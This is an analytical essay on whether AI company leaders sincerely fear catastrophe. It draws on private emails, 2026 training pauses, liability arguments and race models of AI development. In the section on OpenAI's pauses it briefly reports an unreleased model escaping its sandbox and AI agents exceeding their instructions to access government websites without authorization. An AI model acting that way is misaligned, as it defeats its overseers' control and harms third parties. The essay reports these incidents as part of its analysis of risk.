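Private messages are usually better evidence of what leaders believe than speeches, because they are written for fewer people. Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, made years of these messages public.

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that almost certainly no one could. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a new lab in which safety would be a top requirement. In early 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him extreme mental stress. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, told Musk that he and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, shared his fear that Hassabis might use AI to create a dictatorship.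 They also feared that the corporate structure Musk wanted would let Musk do the same.

The founders did worry in private, but in these messages they worried at least as much about who would control AI as about whether it would kill everyone. Altman's emails are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he wanted Musk as a backer and Musk had publicly called AI an existential threat the year before. In his complaint, Musk accuses Altman of deceiving him by playing on his fear of AI's existential dangers. If that is true, the 2015 emails are little evidence of what Altman believed. Musk's messages are harder to dismiss, because he had the money and didn't need to impress anyone.

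When the case went to trial in 2026, the evidence included Brockman's private journal. In a 2017 entry, he had asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The entry, which he presumably wrote only for himself, shows that he was thinking about money, but it doesn't rule out that he was also afraid.

### Executives who play the risk down

For years, the leaders of the companies that sell the most AI mostly played down fears about it, though they would have had reason to spread those fears if fear sold AI. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. The same year Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told *The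 New Yorker* that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

This is only moderate evidence against the advertising explanation. A warning that would just alarm an old company's customers may help a new company stand out. The contrast has also weakened, because senior AI executives at Microsoft and Meta signed the June 2026 letter on biological weapons.

Altman's warnings about AI grew milder as OpenAI grew larger. That could be because he is still worried but his investors and lawyers keep asking him to sound cheerful, or because he used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became a hindrance.

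### Anthropic's staff in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote the next day that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he said. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, though he thought the risk from current models was low.

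Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a gaffe or "fear marketing," since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that the timing counts against the marketing explanation. Bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and no bank preparing such a sale wants the client's head of alignment to announce that there is no plan. Companies normally pay to keep such remarks out of the news. This argument seems right, and Hubinger presumably stood to lose money himself if the post scared investors, so it is fairly good evidence that he believes what he wrote.

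It is weaker evidence about Amodei. Anderson Cooper asked him that month whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) complains that Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about AI for two decades. Someone using doom as advertising would have said yes. But Amodei's answer is hard to reconcile with the 25% he had given a year earlier, unless he was toning down a real fear before the share sale or his estimate had fallen.

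Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares, warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. This was more direct than State of AI had expected. It had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the danger in terms of regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and liability instead. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the warning is better evidence of what the company believes than a statement with no legal consequences. But a warning mostly protects the company that gives it, so a company might include one even if it thought the risk was tiny.

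### Fear as a way to recruit

Coxon, a worried researcher, had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He offers this as evidence that good behavior spreads. It also means that a reputation for caution is worth a great deal to Anthropic in recruiting. R is therefore large, and the company has to give up a lot by an act before that act proves anything about its sincerity.

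The people the company recruited really are afraid, and some of them now run important parts of it. Even if its leaders at first only pretended to be afraid to attract recruits, they would now have to make decisions alongside people who are not pretending.

### Rules for rivals

Musk gave critics their best example of the third explanation. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He incorporated his own AI company the same month. Altman's positions on regulation have also been convenient for OpenAI. He asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm.

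Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a California AI safety law, when such laws were unpopular. But in 2026 it also gave Congress a draft bill that, according to AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system (complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

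Amodei's position in November was that AI regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that complying with a statute should not protect a company from lawsuits, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This would not be expected from someone who wants regulation as a shield. He did not ask for more liability, though. He thought companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary negligence standard.

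On the same day, Altman and Brockman made their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for shared standards that limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An offer that takes effect only if competitors accept it is easy to make, so it reveals little about whether the people making it mean it. If competitors did accept, OpenAI would have to give something up, and its behavior from then on would be much better evidence.

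### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which the company tests it. Heath (2026) reported the decision for *Time* in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Axios described it as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

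In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It did so after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorization. On September 28 it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

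The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but both pauses followed embarrassing failures, and a company that cared only about its reputation or legal exposure would probably have paused too. If, say, a sincere company would pause after such an incident 95% of the time and an insincere one 80% of the time, someone who started out 50% confident that the company was sincere should now be about 54% confident.

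OpenAI may also have had a use for any chips that a pause left idle. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff around the same time. Nobody has shown that the shortage influenced the decision, but it would have made a pause cheaper.

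### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay is more informative, because no incident forced it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company put off pretraining by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Amodei was prepared to delay the training further if necessary.

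Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," but investors don't seem to have minded the cost. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also connects the rise to the announcement. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the company's valuation at its share sale at $1.5 trillion, so a rise of 8% is worth more than $100 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay. But if they were right to welcome the announcement, C was smaller than R, and a company with no fear of catastrophe would have done the same.

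Anthropic announced the delay after it had already sold its shares, which is slight evidence that it wasn't trying to please investors. If it had expected the news to please them, it would have done better to announce it two weeks earlier, before the sale.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 95% less than the delay itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks two to three days is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, and people and chips not busy with pretraining can work on something else.

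Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

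These figures measure safety rather than Anthropic's sacrifice. In principle, a delay could ruin a company and still do the world little good, but safety and sacrifice are probably connected here because Anthropic sells its more capable models. If they arrive only a few days later than planned, it has given up only a few days of its lead. The pause in general releases may well be the larger sacrifice, because it affects revenue directly and Anthropic gave no date for its end.

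Readers of StanislavKrym's blog post raised further doubts. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down without falling behind. That reader also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to reverse than a scheduled date.

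Anthropic has also made it riskier for itself to cheat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September before the delay, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees, and it has since begun working with them. A company faking a pause would have good reason not to let them in.

The delay should make an observer somewhat more confident that Amodei is sincere. If a sincere leader had an 80% chance of ordering the delay and an insincere one had a 50% chance, an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that Amodei was sincere should raise that to about 62%. These percentages are guesses, and an observer who thinks the delay required no sacrifice should barely change their estimate.

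### The dropped pledge and the November statement

A promise made in advance can also show that leaders mean what they say, if breaking it would hurt them. In September 2023, Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The policy committed the company to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give adequate assurance about the risks of its models. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version in February 2026, and had revised that version four more times by July.

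The change would make sense if the pledge had served to attract worried researchers and the company, with thousands of employees, no longer needed it. It would also make sense if a sincere leader had come to think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Nine months later the company delayed training although no pledge required it to, which suggests that the fear had not gone away. But a company that is free to decide when to pause can also decide to continue, and outsiders have fewer commitments to hold it to.

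On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including some who want AI development stopped and some who want it to go as fast as possible. The same nonprofit had organized the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed.

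Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, as warning about a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." Someone who has convinced himself is not lying, so Hendrycks's complaint is closer to the last explanation in the table, a real belief that no longer restrains the company much, than to a charge of insincerity.

A spokesperson for Anthropic answered that the company wants to show that it can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and said it has remained true to this vision. Amodei had given a fuller defense in October, when Calvin asked why Anthropic's conduct didn't match its warnings. Calvin's examples included $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip design team, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the dropped pledge. Amodei replied by listing choices that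 he said had cost the company a lot, including very strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay in releasing its model Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the Department of War.

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Some of the choices would also appeal to a leader who doesn't fear extinction. For example, a patriot might refuse to sell to Chinese companies. The biological safeguards are better evidence, because they reduce one of the specific catastrophes Amodei warns about and hinder paying customers.

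The two lists are compatible. Anthropic often gives up revenue for safety, but it also spends on a scale that only makes sense if it intends to stay ahead. Amodei most likely has a sincere fear that changes some of his decisions but not the largest one, which is to keep building. Musk's private messages suggest that he was sincere a decade ago, but there is less evidence from the years since. Altman is the hardest to judge, because nearly everything he has said about the danger suited his audience at the time.

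### What each explanation implies about liability

If the warnings are insincere, premise 1 is false and the irrelevance argument fails. The leader doesn't already fear catastrophe, so liability isn't redundant, and damages might be the first serious consequence of a catastrophe that the leader has had to consider. This holds whether the leader gave the warnings to impress investors, burden competitors or hire researchers.

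If leaders privately think catastrophe is less likely than they say, they may be underrating the danger, which would weaken liability as a deterrent. For a company that can pay at most $50 billion, a 1% chance of a judgment for catastrophe is an expected liability of $500 million, but a leader who puts the chance at one in 100,000 will budget $500,000. Liability would still affect how that company handles smaller harms that it does expect, such as fraud or hacking carried out with its models. For the largest harms, someone other than the leader, such as an insurer, would have to estimate the risk.

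Simple exaggeration weakens premise 1 much less. A leader who says 25% but believes 5% still expects a one-in-twenty chance of a disaster that could kill them and everyone they know, which is plenty for the irrelevance argument. To refute that argument by questioning the leaders' sincerity, critics would have to show that the leaders hardly believe in the danger at all, and the evidence for that is weak, at least in Amodei's case.

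If the leaders' fear is real but kept apart from their decisions, premise 1 is true and the problem is with premise 3, that the fear already affects what the company does. A finance department doesn't budget for its chief executive's fear, but it does budget for insurance premiums. Liability could therefore influence the company through its budget even though the fear does not.

If the leaders' fear is sincere and affects their decisions, the irrelevance argument passes its first test. The argument still needs an explanation of how someone can take seriously a real chance of killing everyone and keep building.

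## Why someone who fears catastrophe may still build

Premise 3 of the irrelevance argument is that the leaders' fear already affects their decisions, and that they scale anyway. Even if the fear is sincere, its effect on a decision depends on more than its strength. A leader may bear only a small share of the loss, or expect the catastrophe to happen whether or not the company builds. A leader may also believe that the company makes catastrophe less likely, or expect so much good from AI that the risk seems worth taking.

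### Most of the loss would fall on others

The simplest explanation is an externality, meaning that most of the harm would fall on other people. In an example for AI Impacts, Katja Grace describes someone who deploys a model with a 1% risk of ending humanity's future to save their career. Suppose they value that future at V times their career, and the model has a probability p of ending it. Her reasoning implies that they deploy when p × V is less than 1. With V at 10, the upper limit in her example, they deploy at any risk below 10%.

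At 25%, the same person would face an expected loss worth 2.5 careers to save one career, and would call the project off. They would go ahead only if they valued humanity's survival at less than four times their job. Some people may, but Grace's claim is about people with normal values. Her example therefore fits a system-level risk of around 1% much better than a world-level risk like the one Amodei described.

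Several things make small risks easy to take. The harm may come decades after the decision, and people give little weight to strangers in the future. Grace notes that few people send much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. She also describes someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI system for $100. This person believes such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and is bothered by it, but their own contribution is tiny and they aren't willing to pay an extra $9,900 to avoid it.

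Small risks add up, though. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's personal limit, under which an extinction risk below 2% would not be reason enough to halt AI development. If companies accepted a 2% extinction risk with each new release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At Grace's 1%, it would take 69. The people approving each release could call its risk tolerable without anyone ever agreeing to the cumulative risk.

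The externality is an inadequate explanation because the leader would die too. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and the passenger's two closest relatives. No sane passenger would agree. Indifference to strangers can't explain why someone would accept much worse odds for themselves and their own children.

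Wealth should make a leader even less willing to risk death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) estimates that an average American values a year of life at about six times a year's spending. The multiple rises with wealth because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty, while dying would still take everything from them. Under one common assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value, his formula implies that a person who spends 100 times the average values a year of life at about 700 times their yearly spending. A billionaire should therefore be among the people least willing to risk death for another billion. So the externality can explain why a leader approves one more release at a 1% risk, but not why anyone would take a 25% gamble for money, unless they think the gamble will go ahead without them.

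### If others would build it anyway

Many leaders seem to think AI will be built whether or not they take part. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make the Terminator real, but had concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes this passage and his remark that even if the outcome were bad, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Altman had made a similar argument in his 2015 email to Musk.

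A counterfactual discount is a reduction in the weight a person gives a risk because others would create it anyway. Suppose a leader puts the world's risk of catastrophe at 20% if the company keeps building. The decision then depends on what the risk would be if the company stopped.

| Risk if the company builds | Risk if it stops | Effect of building | What the fear favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.5% | Adds 0.5 points | Stopping |
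| 20% | 20% | None | Neither |
| 20% | 21% | Removes 1 point | Building |

To compare these with money, suppose the leader would give up $100 billion to prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise certain. In the first row, stopping removes half a point of risk, which is worth $500 million. In the second it removes nothing. In the third it adds a point, so the leader has a $1 billion reason to keep going. If the next model is expected to earn $2 billion in profit, the company builds it in all three cases. If no other company could build such models, stopping would remove the whole 20% risk, which is worth $20 billion, and the same leader would readily give up the $2 billion.

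The discount leaves most of the risk out of every company's calculations. Suppose five companies together create a 20% risk of catastrophe, the risk would be zero if none of them built, and each correctly believes that stopping alone would lower it by half a percentage point. Those reductions add up to 2.5 points, so the other 17.5 don't count in any company's decision. Grace made the general point in 2022, when she wrote that people who would refuse to deploy a dangerous system if the choice were theirs alone have reason to deploy it if they expect others to.

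Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives an extreme version. Two rivals race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a catastrophe would hit both of them no matter who caused it. The harm from a catastrophe then reduces the value of going first and the value of waiting equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, however large it is. Tan calls the conditions under which both rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region," and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The harm cancels out only if waiting doesn't make a rival any safer, as in the second row of the table. A cost that fell only on the company responsible, such as liability, would not cancel out.

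### Racing to the precipice

The worked example takes the 20% as given, but in an earlier model the competition itself creates the danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

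A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's winning, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

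If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk to try to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team matters, and a leader with a close rival drops its precautions. The table gives the probabilities of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
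| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge generally make a disaster more likely in this model. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the range of capabilities (μ) at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and the range of capabilities are both low, but it is never safer than knowing none.

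Disaster is the worst outcome for every team, yet five teams that know nothing about capabilities still settle on precautions that fail 60% of the time, because no team can do better by changing only its own level of precaution. The result depends heavily on enmity (e). If e falls from 1 to 0.4, the same teams choose total safety.

In this model, a leader's fear of disaster matters less than how it compares with their fear of losing. OpenAI's founders worried that Hassabis might use AI to create a dictatorship, which is a reason to set e fairly high. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent implied a value close to 1 in September 2026 when he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters."

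### When rivals can see each other stop

A counterfactual discount assumes that a company's rivals will carry on if it stops. If its stopping would lead them to stop too, the company controls far more than half a point of the risk and loses most of its excuse. This can't happen in the 2013 model, because each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the others do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Developing the technology further raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good. Neither firm cares about anyone else. If another month of work would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% and carries a 1% risk of ending them, the firm will do the work whatever its rival does. If the risk is 5% instead, it would rather stop if its rival stops too.

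In that second situation, the firms stop as long as each sees at once what the other does and both know the other is rational. A firm that stops can count on its rival to notice and follow. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may instead race until disaster is certain. They may also do so if each suspects the other is a fanatic who will never stop, and when trust is low enough, racing to certain disaster is the only possible outcome. Faster news doesn't always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

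The finding that information usually helps need not conflict with the 2013 paper, because the two concern different information. A company has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped. An AI company would like to let competitors verify its pauses without revealing how capable its next model is, which may be hard.

A second model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms choose their speed instead of only stopping or going. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can keep to the pace of safety research without government enforcement. In between, either outcome is possible. Suppose developing together at full speed would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and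 safety research moves at half that speed. Both firms then earn more by keeping to the pace of safety research than by racing once racing carries an effective risk of more than 5% a year. This restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build up a longer lead before the other finds out.

These models cover two firms that agree about the risk. The real race has at least five firms, and their leaders' stated odds of catastrophe range from "very low" to 25%. Still, the models show that a purely selfish company might stop at a risk well below those the leaders have named, if it trusted its rivals and could check on them.

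### Calls to slow down together

A leader who reasons this way should want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to slow down alone. Hassabis and Amodei said roughly this in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange.

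In June Anthropic proposed that the leading developers find a way to pause together and check that their rivals had paused. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, the company warned that without a global mechanism, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. OpenAI had just argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should make such decisions.

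That summer more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They wrote that no lab could slow down on its own because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, and that Altman told reporters he had discussed the "need to pace" development with White House officials. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

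In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a coordinated slowdown, which Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon backed. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn from, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he wrote, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead.

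In the worked example, a joint slowdown that cut the world-level risk from 20% to 12% would be worth $8 billion to the leader who would pay $100 billion to prevent a certain catastrophe. Stopping alone would be worth $500 million at most. A leader can therefore consistently lobby for a joint slowdown while declining to stop alone. Calls for a joint slowdown are some evidence that the leaders discount the risk because of their rivals rather than out of indifference.

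A company that would slow down if it could trust its rivals should want audits for everyone. AI companies haven't consistently supported ways to check on one another, which weakens the evidence for this explanation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Anthropic let outside evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, which fits the explanation better.

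### The race to the top

Amodei thinks Anthropic lowers the risk, which puts him in the third row of the table, where stopping would raise it. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top." Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Rivals copy the practices that win it researchers and sometimes customers. Its published analyses of risk help the public and governments oversee the industry. He wrote in November that a company run like this could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

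He added that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build it, and that well-made AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Both arguments give Anthropic a reason to stay near the front, and he says the race to the top works best for the company in the lead.

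Critics reply that each new entrant speeds up all the others, which Amodei concedes. The history of the field supports them. Altman wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google, and Amodei and Musk later left OpenAI and started rivals to it. Each could say he was adding a more responsible competitor, and the result was a race among many companies instead of one or two. In the 2013 model, extra teams usually add to the danger even when they are as careful as the existing ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that a race to build AI as capable as people is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One reason it gives is that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

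Anthropic lowers the world's risk of catastrophe only if its example reduces that risk by more than the competition it adds increases it, and nobody has measured either effect. If its example takes off 3 percentage points and its competition adds 2, the world is a point safer with the company in it. If the competition adds 4, the world is a point more dangerous. A founder will find it hard to judge this impartially, since the answer determines whether his life's work serves humanity or should be shut down.

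Leading is also less of an advantage than it may seem. In a footnote, Amodei writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't ahead. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its good influence from second or third place while doing less to hurry the others, and its decision to delay training for six weeks may partly reflect this. The argument is a better reason for Anthropic to exist than for it to have the most capable model.

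Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. That promise goes further than a counterfactual discount would require. Someone who cared only about the difference their own choice makes would have no reason to promise this, because the catastrophe would happen anyway if rivals carried on. Either Amodei expects others to follow if Anthropic stops for such a reason, or he thinks some things are wrong to do even when refusing changes nothing.

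### How much risk the benefits could justify

Amodei has also talked about AI's potential benefits. In the interview where he put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, he added that this left a 75% to 90% chance that "everything goes fine!" His reasons are partly personal. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

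Jones tried to work out how much risk such benefits could justify for society. In his first model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for every year that people use it. The model says people should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of spending, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. A year of life is worth about 6 years of spending today, and that figure rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal.

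In the model, if γ is 1, people should run AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer and the value of life reaches 10, even though this carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, which is below 6. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration. Probably no one can tell whether the real risk is 1% or 2%, and without knowing that, a leader can't use this model to decide whether to run AI for decades or not at all.

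In Jones's second model, society faces a single gamble in which it either dies out immediately or gets the benefits. He calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. Halving the death rate raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
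| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth would not justify a risk above about 7%, because wealth can improve a person's life only up to a point. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they make up for some of the years lost to extinction. Amodei's 25% is just under the highest justifiable risk if AI doubles the human lifespan, but far above it if AI only makes people rich. That may be a coincidence, and his 25% was not necessarily a figure for extinction, but it suggests that his hopes for medicine matter more to the case for building than any forecast of economic growth.

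Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make AI risk a serious subject and co-wrote the 2013 race model, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise life expectancy despite a risk x of immediate death for everyone, as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

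*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that accepting a risk of catastrophe of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks. This partly answers the objection that leaders would not risk their own lives. They will eventually die anyway, and a leader in late middle age who expects AI to cure aging may see building it as the best chance of survival.

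Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in his newsletter that February, under the heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). The heading summarized Bostrom's position, not necessarily Clark's, but the argument has clearly reached the company's leadership.

Häggström strongly objects that Bostrom, as Bostrom himself admits, counts only people alive now and not future generations. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and Bostrom never discusses whether anyone should ask them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström would want at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. These are good reasons to think the gamble is wrong, but they don't rule it out as a motive for the people taking it. Häggström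 suspects that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than money does, and fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage him.

The argument from benefits has a different weakness as an explanation of the racing. The 97% limit comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, but a company can also build it later. Bostrom also calculates how long it would be best to wait. If the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months if people value future years as much as present ones, and 2.6 years if they discount the future by 3% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the delays are 9.4 and 11.3 years. Launching at once is best when the risk is very low or safety research is progressing too slowly to justify waiting. In the version Bostrom posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with advice not to fixate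 on the specific numbers.

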